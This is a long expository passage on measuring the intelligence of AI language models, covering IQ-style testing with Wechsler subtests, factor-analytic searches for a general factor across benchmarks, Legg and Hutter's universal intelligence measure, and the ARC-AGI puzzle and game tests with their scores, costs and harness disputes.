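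Claude Sonnet 4's score on the boxes shown as images is poor evidence about its memory, because the model evidently could not read positions off the grid. In an average run of 144 guesses, it named a nonexistent box 83 times and gave no usable answer another 44 times. Results also varied between identical runs. On the easier image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is far too much variation to draw conclusions from a single run.

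### When the manual does not fit

An examiner using Wechsler's manual looks up a person's result in a table for their age. A language model has no comparable age. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Another choice would have changed the scores, just as the same number of right answers gives a ten-year-old and a twelve-year-old different IQs. Norms for seventy-year-olds would probably raise a model's score for matrices, since fluid reasoning declines with age, but not its score for vocabulary, so the shape of the profile would change too.

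In the digit span test, a person hears each digit once and has to remember it, but a model receives the whole series as text and can refer back to it while answering. For a person, the equivalent would be copying the digits from a card. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that access to the full text gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

NeuroCognition offers a way to estimate the effect of such an advantage. In the box task, the models always saw a list of their earlier moves. When the 11 people saw the same list, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, and they blamed forgetting for nearly all the errors they made without it. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore argue that the list removes the need to remember and leaves only the need to use the information. That is reasonable, but it means that the usual human score partly measures memory, unlike the model's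 score.

Models' speed cannot be scored in a way that is comparable to people's. Several Wechsler subtests require the person to search rows of symbols or copy them with a pencil against the clock. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues left these out, and under the manual's rules a full-scale IQ cannot be calculated without them. They could have timed the models' replies instead, but replies arrive faster on better hardware and slower when many other people are using the service. Mental arithmetic scores are also hard to compare, because people must work without pencil and paper, while a model that writes out its steps has the equivalent of paper, which Peirce said Jevons's machine lacked.

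Whether the tester shows or describes the pictures can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the harder box task with images alone and 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a verbal description, which contained no new information about the boxes. A tester could defend adding the description to measure reasoning, but not when following Wechsler's manual, because seeing the relevant parts is part of the task.

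The wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options also affect results. The examiner's script in the manual includes words like "Listen", and some models answered that they could not hear, or that they were listening, instead of repeating the digits. Changing the answer format can reverse a ranking. On the written matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56 percent right and GPT-5 got 54 percent when choosing from eight options. When they had to produce the answer themselves, GPT-5 got 61 percent and Claude got 39. The nine people averaged 43 percent with options and 44 without. In one set of 18 story problems, GPT-4 got 16 right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second.

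Contamination is hardest to rule out for well-known tests. As *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out, the questions and answers of many public benchmarks have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Jaš and Gams suspect that this happened with the Mensa test, partly because older models do better on it than on the private one. The 15-point difference between the best scores in September 2025 is consistent with contamination, but the private puzzles may also be harder or have less accurate norms. The best score on the private test also rose by 55 points in 16 months, which contamination with the Mensa questions cannot easily explain.

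### The ceiling

Suppose a test has 60 items, and the norm group averages 40 with a standard deviation of 8. Two systems that answer every item correctly each have a z-score of (60 − 40) / 8 = 2.5 and an IQ of 138. If the first system then solves 10 of 100 much harder questions and the second solves 95, their IQs stay the same, because those questions are not on the test.

Adding the questions does not help much. If nobody in the norm group can answer any of them, the group's mean and standard deviation stay at 40 and 8. The first system now has 70 points and an IQ of 156, and the second has 155 points and an IQ of 316. An IQ of 316 does not correspond to anyone's rank in any human population. The score depends on how many hard questions the tester added, and with 200 of them it could be higher. Norms cannot support even a score of 170, since fewer than two people in a million should score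 that high and a norm group of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none.

Some language models already score at the ceiling of subtests in Wechsler's scale. All ten models in the 2024 study repeated nine digits, the most that the test allows, and so did 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29. The later tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues go up to 1,600 digits or letters, but Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro answered every item of all four memory subtests correctly, so that ceiling is too low as well. GPT-4o got the highest possible score in arithmetic in 2024, so that subtest could not distinguish it from the AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

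The bottom of the scale also hides differences between models. Three of the six models that took the picture subtests in 2024 had a perceptual index of 50, the lowest possible, but some may have done worse than others. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues have proposed comparing models with an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and updating the tests regularly. That would keep the differences visible, but the score would no longer be an IQ because it would compare a model with other models instead of with people.

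### What the scores are good for

The main argument for IQ-style scores is that many people have some idea of what an IQ of 125 means, even if they have never heard of a particular benchmark. Human norms also show how unusual a profile is. Hardly any person has a gap as large as the 83 points between GPT-4o's verbal and perceptual indexes. A list of benchmark results could have shown that the model was worse with pictures, but not how rare such a gap is in people.

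The single number is much less useful. Averaging GPT-4o's three indexes gives 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person but describes none of the model's abilities. Chen complains that the media mislead the public by applying human measures to AI while ignoring the differences between AI and people. The familiarity of IQ scores makes this worse, because readers bring to the number everything they associate with a person who has that IQ.

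Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that tests of this kind do not predict what users need. They compared models on abstract puzzles, people's preferences between answers, and practical work such as coding, and the rankings differed. They add that two systems with the same average score may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other on trivial ones. They would rather evaluate how widely and reliably a model performs.

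NeuroCognition only partly supports this objection. Across its ten models, the overall score correlated 0.86 with an average of 11 widely used benchmarks, which is high, though the sample is very small. But scores on the matrix images alone correlated only 0.09 with that average. In people, matrix puzzles are among the best single indicators of general ability, and most online IQ tests consist of them.

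## The search for a general factor in language models

An IQ score compares a model with people. Researchers can also compare models with one another, as Spearman compared schoolchildren, which requires no human norm group. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest, calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and apply factor analysis to the correlations.

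A general factor found in this way describes differences between models, not how capable they are. A group of weak models can show a strong general factor if the same models score higher than the rest on every test. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no differences to analyse. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, therefore distinguish such a factor from "artificial general intelligence" in the usual sense of human-level ability.

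### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from a public collection of results called HELM. The team included Andrew Conway, one of the psychologists behind process overlap theory. Scores on the tasks correlated 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variation in scores. The team named these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors correlated only moderately with one another, from 0.22 to 0.51.

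Models trained further to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) but lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). A single scale from weak to strong would have hidden this difference. But the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. The 29 models also lacked variety, because 21 came from three developers, often as different sizes of the same model.

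Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, where anyone could submit a model for testing. Many models were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac removed entries with similar results, or with similar names and the same size, until 591 remained. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

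They had expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. That model produced impossible values, including negative variances. They then settled on a general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading with knowledge. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

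Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, which reduces random error, and a model doesn't get tired. But even the shorter tests correlated 0.63 on average. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, with nothing on spatial ability, and similar tests correlate more strongly. This can't be the whole explanation either, since even the verbal subtests of Wechsler's scales correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

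Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They took this mainly as a sign that the benchmarks were redundant and used it to argue for new tests of more basic abilities.

The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tasks. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of plain text prediction, which formed their own factor, and the two later studies had no such tests. The number also depends on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors with a fairly permissive rule. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors that explain more variation than factors found in random numbers. It indicated a single factor for the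 data of Ilić and Gignac, Haznitrama and colleagues, and Zhu.

Percentages of variation are also hard to compare between studies. *BenchScope* (2026) applies the method to the separate tasks inside a benchmark instead of to total scores. The first principal component accounts for 50.5 percent of the variation in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, but only 16.5 percent in BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. Chance affects scores on single tasks more than total scores, so lower figures like these do not necessarily mean the models' abilities are less general.

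### A general factor from progress alone

Newer models usually do better than older ones on almost every benchmark. This can produce a general factor even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that four old models and four new ones take two benchmarks:

| Generation | Scores on the two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Old | (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20), (30, 30) |
| New | (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80), (90, 90) |

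Among the old models, each benchmark has a mean of 25, so every score is 5 points above or below it. The products of the paired deviations are 25, −25, −25 and 25, which add up to 0, so the correlation is zero. The same is true of the new models. When all eight are analysed together, however, the mean is 55. The products now add up to 7,200 and the squared deviations on each benchmark to 7,400:

r = 7,200 / 7,400 = 0.97

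When scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, which here is about 99 percent. Yet among models of the same generation, a model's score on one benchmark does not help predict its score on the other.

Psychologists faced the same problem with children. Children's scores can correlate because some are more mature than others, so psychologists compared each child with others of the same age.

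Krakauer made a similar correction for language models. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and found that date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation. He then analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten correlations remained positive.

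Zhu repeated the exercise with more recent models, using a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had usable results for 421 configurations, and the same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in their general factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share of the common variation by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5 percent. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and so recorded the prediction as failed.

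Progress therefore inflates the general factor in these samples but does not explain all of it. Models that score above the trend for their time on one benchmark tend to do so on the others too. However, subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady progress, and some of the remaining correlation may come from periods when models improved faster.

The corrected figures may in turn understate the factor. If newer models are better because they have more general ability, removing the trend also removes some of the ability researchers want to measure. Zhu makes this point, noting that the trend includes real improvements in data, algorithms and training.

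### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer also argued that the general factor had grown stronger and then weaker. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers had not reported 58 percent of the scores, so most of his calculations use far fewer models. For the comparison over time he used four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs).

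| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so the models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Developers then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models did especially well on hard mathematics and science, and less well on tests of recall.

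The 64 percent figure comes from four models, far too few to show a decline. Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four benchmarks provide too little data for parallel analysis. In his check on the seven models of the previous period, random scores produced a first component of 64 percent or more about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with only four models.

He has somewhat better evidence from five benchmarks, on which the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third periods. But each period had only seven models. He showed that the first component was larger than chance would produce in both periods, which does not establish that the drop between them was more than chance. Some benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When most models score near the top, their scores vary little, and correlations shrink much as they did among the selected students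 at Columbia. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, instead of dividing them into periods, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90 percent.

His counts of correlations are also inconsistent. The abstract correctly reports 28 pairwise correlations for eight benchmarks, but a later passage reports 28 for six benchmarks, which should be 15, and another reports 15 for five, which should be 10. These errors don't affect the finding that all the correlations were positive, though the correlation between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU was only 0.04.

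Krakauer also concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but his correlations do not support this. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on another. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever they measure.

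The correlations that remained positive may reflect narrower abilities beneath the general factor. MATH still correlated 0.59 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval. But these correlations are not very stable. When Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

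### Separating capability from scale

Models also differ in size, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated 0.54 with their general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Size probably mattered more than progress over time in their sample, because half the entries in the larger set it came from were submitted within about five months of each other.

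Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such general factors are mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. Size explained nearly half of the differences between models' scores on this factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average psychologists find between tests given to people.

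Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores. Three main factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. The abilities also appeared at different sizes. Performance improved first on simple tasks, such as counting objects, and later on tasks that require some judgment, such as recognising sarcasm. For the most part, only the largest models could keep track of objects as they changed places.

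Kearns concluded that including size had shown the general factor to be illusory, but he had also transformed the scores. Accuracy usually rises along an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the transformation was meant to straighten it. With the transformation but no information about size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as there could above Thurstone's primary abilities.

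In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. A general factor plus one factor for each benchmark was better than a single factor at predicting answers they had held back. Six unrelated factors predicted almost as well but fitted the correlations worse. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to a model's size and about 9 percent to who had contributed it.

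They also warn that many entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. A sample of 4,000 such models is like a sample of 4,000 people from a few families, so results based on it look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac removed the most obvious duplicates but could not make the remaining models independent.

### What the factor might be

Size is the best-supported cause of the correlations, because researchers can vary it deliberately. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Google trained its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, from about 4 to 16 billion parameters, and performance on 27 tests improved with size. But a larger model may do better on many tasks because its size gives it more general ability, much as researchers have proposed that brain size partly explains g in people. Kearns's objection is therefore strong only against the claim that the factor measures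 something independent of size.

Developers rarely publish the size of their most advanced models, so researchers usually cannot check the effect of size. Zhu used release date instead and, after accounting for it, found that the amount of computation used in training added little.

Krakauer also considers the models' shared design and training data. Nearly all the models use the transformer design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A feature that all models share equally cannot explain why some score higher than others, but it could explain why extra training improves so many abilities at once. The correlations would then come from differences in the amount of training or the quality of the data. Contamination could have a similar effect if some developers' data contained more of the answers to all the benchmarks.

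Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A company with enough money and staff can prepare its model for all of them, while a smaller one may not be able to prepare for any. This would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores even if the preparation did not help with anything else. The best check would be whether the factor predicts performance on tasks nobody had prepared for. Haznitrama and colleagues' results are mixed. The overall NeuroCognition score correlated strongly with the benchmark average, but the score for matrix images hardly correlated with it.

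Differences in developers' priorities may also explain some of the variation that a general factor leaves out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability, which predicts most of their benchmark scores well. It also reports an analysis by Burnham that found a second component. This component, which he called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models.

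Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven to test how much a single number leaves out. Although parallel analysis had supported keeping only one factor, three factors predicted scores slightly better than one with the most accurate statistical methods, but worse with others. A general index therefore summarizes these benchmarks well, but probably not completely.

Thomson's argument applies here too, since many overlapping processes would produce the same correlations as a single ability. The analyses described here cannot show which explanation is correct, because they all use finished models. AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to find out. They can train copies of one model on different material and see, for example, whether extra mathematics also improves reading.

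### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure that it was intelligence. They thought there might be more evidence that it was achievement, as Gignac and Szodorai define it. Most of the 12 tests covered school and professional subjects that are also in the models' training text.

The tests were also poor measures of fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac used three of them to measure it, but two were mathematical. In the third, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. None of the three resembled Raven's matrices. Ilić and Gignac added that models of the time often failed to apply what they had learned to new situations, and made mistakes that people of low ability would avoid.

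On the other side, Ilić and Gignac noted that developers know they should not train models on the benchmarks themselves. To the extent that developers comply, the models partly meet the harder level of Detterman's challenge, which requires a computer to organise information without methods prepared for the test. Ilić and Gignac's article leaves the question open, although Krakauer describes them as deciding in favour of achievement.

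Even a stronger general factor in language models might reflect better training rather than greater general ability. Spearman found his hierarchy of correlations largely in school marks, which measure achievement, and pupils who have had better teaching may do better in every subject. Researchers would need tests with problems that are new to the models, including good tests of fluid reasoning, to find out whether the same models still score highest.

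## Definitions and tests written for machines: universal intelligence and ARC-AGI

An IQ score depends on the people in the norm group, and a general factor in AI models depends on which models a researcher compares. To avoid these dependencies, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet, another AI researcher, defined it as efficiency in learning new skills. Legg and Hutter's definition has remained mostly theoretical, while Chollet's led to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the leading AI companies use to compare their models.

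### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts that they condensed some 70 earlier definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is:

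Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it |
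| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1 |

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weights also add up to at most 1, so the sum stays finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

Suppose there were only three environments, each with a left and a right button. One agent always presses left. The other experiments until it learns which button gives the reward, and loses a fifth of the reward in doing so.

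| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Always presses left | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The paying button alternates | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right pays, but only when pressed twice running | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Always presses left: 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.625

Learns: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.7

The learner scores higher overall, although the other agent beats it in the environment with the largest weight.

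### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The usual reply is that a definition can be correct even if people can only approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the sum by generating random programs in a very small programming language, running agents in the environments these programs described, and averaging the rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the average already gives them more weight.

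The choice of programming language, or reference machine, is a more serious problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose that in a second language the three environments need 1, 3 and 4 bits. The agent that always presses left then scores 0.5 + 0.0625 + 0 = 0.5625, and the learner scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55, so changing the language alone reverses their ranking.

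Defenders can cite a theorem that an environment's complexity in any two such languages differs by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment. But a difference of 10 bits changes the environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Requiring a very simple reference machine excludes languages designed to favour a particular agent, but still leaves many to choose from. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of machine can put any computable agent close to the top of the scale. The choice of reference machine therefore affects the score much as the choice of norm group affects an IQ, but it is harder to justify because a norm group at least represents a real population.

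*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the weights for another reason. It agrees that intelligence is linked to making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is different from giving simple situations more weight. A doctor, for example, has to choose well for a particular patient, however long a program it would take to simulate that patient.

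### Tests for any kind of agent

José Hernández-Orallo, who had helped devise the C-test for letter series, wanted a practical test that could compare people, animals and programs. In 2010 he and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test based on ideas like Legg and Hutter's. The agent starts in a simple environment and moves to harder ones when it does well. The examiner can stop at any time, and a longer session gives a more accurate result. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, the test takes speed into account. Rewards can be negative or positive, so an agent that acts at random should average zero.

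In 2011 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a simplified test of universal intelligence to people and to Q-learning, a basic method by which a program learns from rewards. The two did about equally well. Few people would conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a human, since it could do almost nothing else that people can do. The test avoided favouring people, but its environments may have been too simple and too short to show what people are good at.

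### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet accepted that intelligence involves many environments but thought that measuring success in them was a mistake. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. As with the programs written to pass IQ tests, a chess program's strength may owe more to the intelligence of the people who wrote it than to any general ability of its own. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form:

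intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already met. Suppose two systems reach full skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. Both start with 2 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first scores 0.8 / (2 + 2) = 0.2, and the second scores 0.8 / (2 + 98) = 0.008. Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by program length, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it can't be computed.

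Chollet took from psychometrics the idea of inferring a broad ability from a varied set of tasks, and the distinction between fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge. He also wanted tests to be reliable, valid and standardised. But he thought ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable for machines because some parts test acquired knowledge and developers can prepare for the familiar item types. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has no language or pictures of real objects, and every puzzle is supposed to need a new rule. He thought general intelligence had to be relative to some range of tasks rather than measured on a universal scale, and he chose the range that people can handle.

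### Solving a grid puzzle

Puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI usually have two to five demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and then draw the "after" grid for a new case, cell by cell.

In an easy invented example, the first demonstration shows a red square that starts at the top of an otherwise empty grid and ends at the bottom of the same column. The rule could be that objects fall, or that red squares move to the bottom row. In the second demonstration, a red square starts at the top of a column with a blue square at the bottom, and ends up resting on the blue one. This rules out the bottom-row rule, so the answer to the new case is to let everything fall until something stops it.

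Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give a harder puzzle. The first grid contains several coloured objects and a framed rectangle with holes in it, while the second consists only of the rectangle, with the holes filled. A solver can work it out in three steps:

1. The second grid has the same contents as the frame, so everything outside the frame has to go.
2. Each hole has the same shape as one of the objects but a different size, so the objects have to grow or shrink.
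3. Each resized object goes into the hole that matches its shape.

ARC-AGI tasks require no schooling, but they do require what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that an object remains the same object when it moves, along with counting and simple geometry.

### Three versions and their human baselines

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 with 800 public puzzles and a smaller private set. Competitions revealed its weaknesses. In 2020 the best program solved 20 percent of the private puzzles, but 49 percent were solved by at least one entry, mostly by brute-force search through possible rules. The organisers also reused 100 private puzzles for four years and released about 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave competitors a little information about them. Only two people had tested the private puzzles, and they scored 97 and 98 percent.

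Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, or made each step depend on the one before, to make brute-force search less useful. The foundation tested 407 people in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved.

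People solved 62 percent of the puzzles they attempted in these sessions. The foundation still describes ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans because at least two people solved each puzzle, which was a condition for including it. The figure of 100 percent therefore follows from how the foundation chose the puzzles. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all, and a model that scored 70 percent could be ahead of most of the people tested.

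ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions, and gets no instructions or stated goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what would count as winning, and plan how to get there. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether a single program, at most half as long as two separate programs, could solve both.

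The scoring is also closer to Chollet's definition. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that it compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. An agent scores 100 percent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline, which the foundation drew from about 500 people. But only moves in the game count as actions, so the score doesn't reflect how long a model reasons between moves or how much training it had beforehand.

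### How scores and costs moved

Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 only reached about 34 percent. The main advance came instead from systems that adapt to each puzzle, by training briefly on its demonstrations or by reasoning at length before answering. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76 percent at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at about $20,000. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

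The next two versions did not last nearly as long. ARC Prize published most of the percentages below, which come from puzzles and games it keeps off the public internet. The older scores are for comparison.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 17.0 | 1.6 | | |
| o3, medium effort (May 2025) | 53.0 | 3.0 | | |
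| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software around the model. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest standard scores, in which Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, their order is reversed.

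Costs also fell. Within about a year of the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 needed only about $12 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel. The foundation's competitions have a much tighter limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winners reached 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle. In the results announced on 4 December 2026, the top score was 91.25 percent, and four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize.

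### More computation

If Chollet is right about what his test measures, rising scores should mean that systems are learning more efficiently. But scores could also rise because developers use more computation on each puzzle or train their models on similar ones.

More computation explains some individual results. The o3 preview scored 12 points higher when it used about a hundred times as much computation. Many of the 2025 competition entries used what the organisers call refinement loops, in which the system proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the demonstrations and revises it. But computation per puzzle cannot explain the whole trend, because later models scored higher for much less money.

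On ARC-AGI-3, a higher score can cost less than a lower one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort, but 62.7 percent for $26,000 at maximum effort. Better reasoning led to fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

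The argument over harnesses began in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple games when it had solved longstanding mathematical problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the difficulty to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. A standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while one adapted to a particular model comes closer to showing what it can do when people use it with suitable software.

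Some outside teams raised scores further. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent with its own agent system, and Zeng and colleagues reached about 99 percent with older Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it. Both results are for the public games, which the software's designers could study. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. These results show that existing models could solve the games with help, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model would do on games its developers had never seen.

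### More training on similar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation itself believes that training on similar puzzles has raised scores on the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. Private test puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. The foundation's best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle written in digits, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

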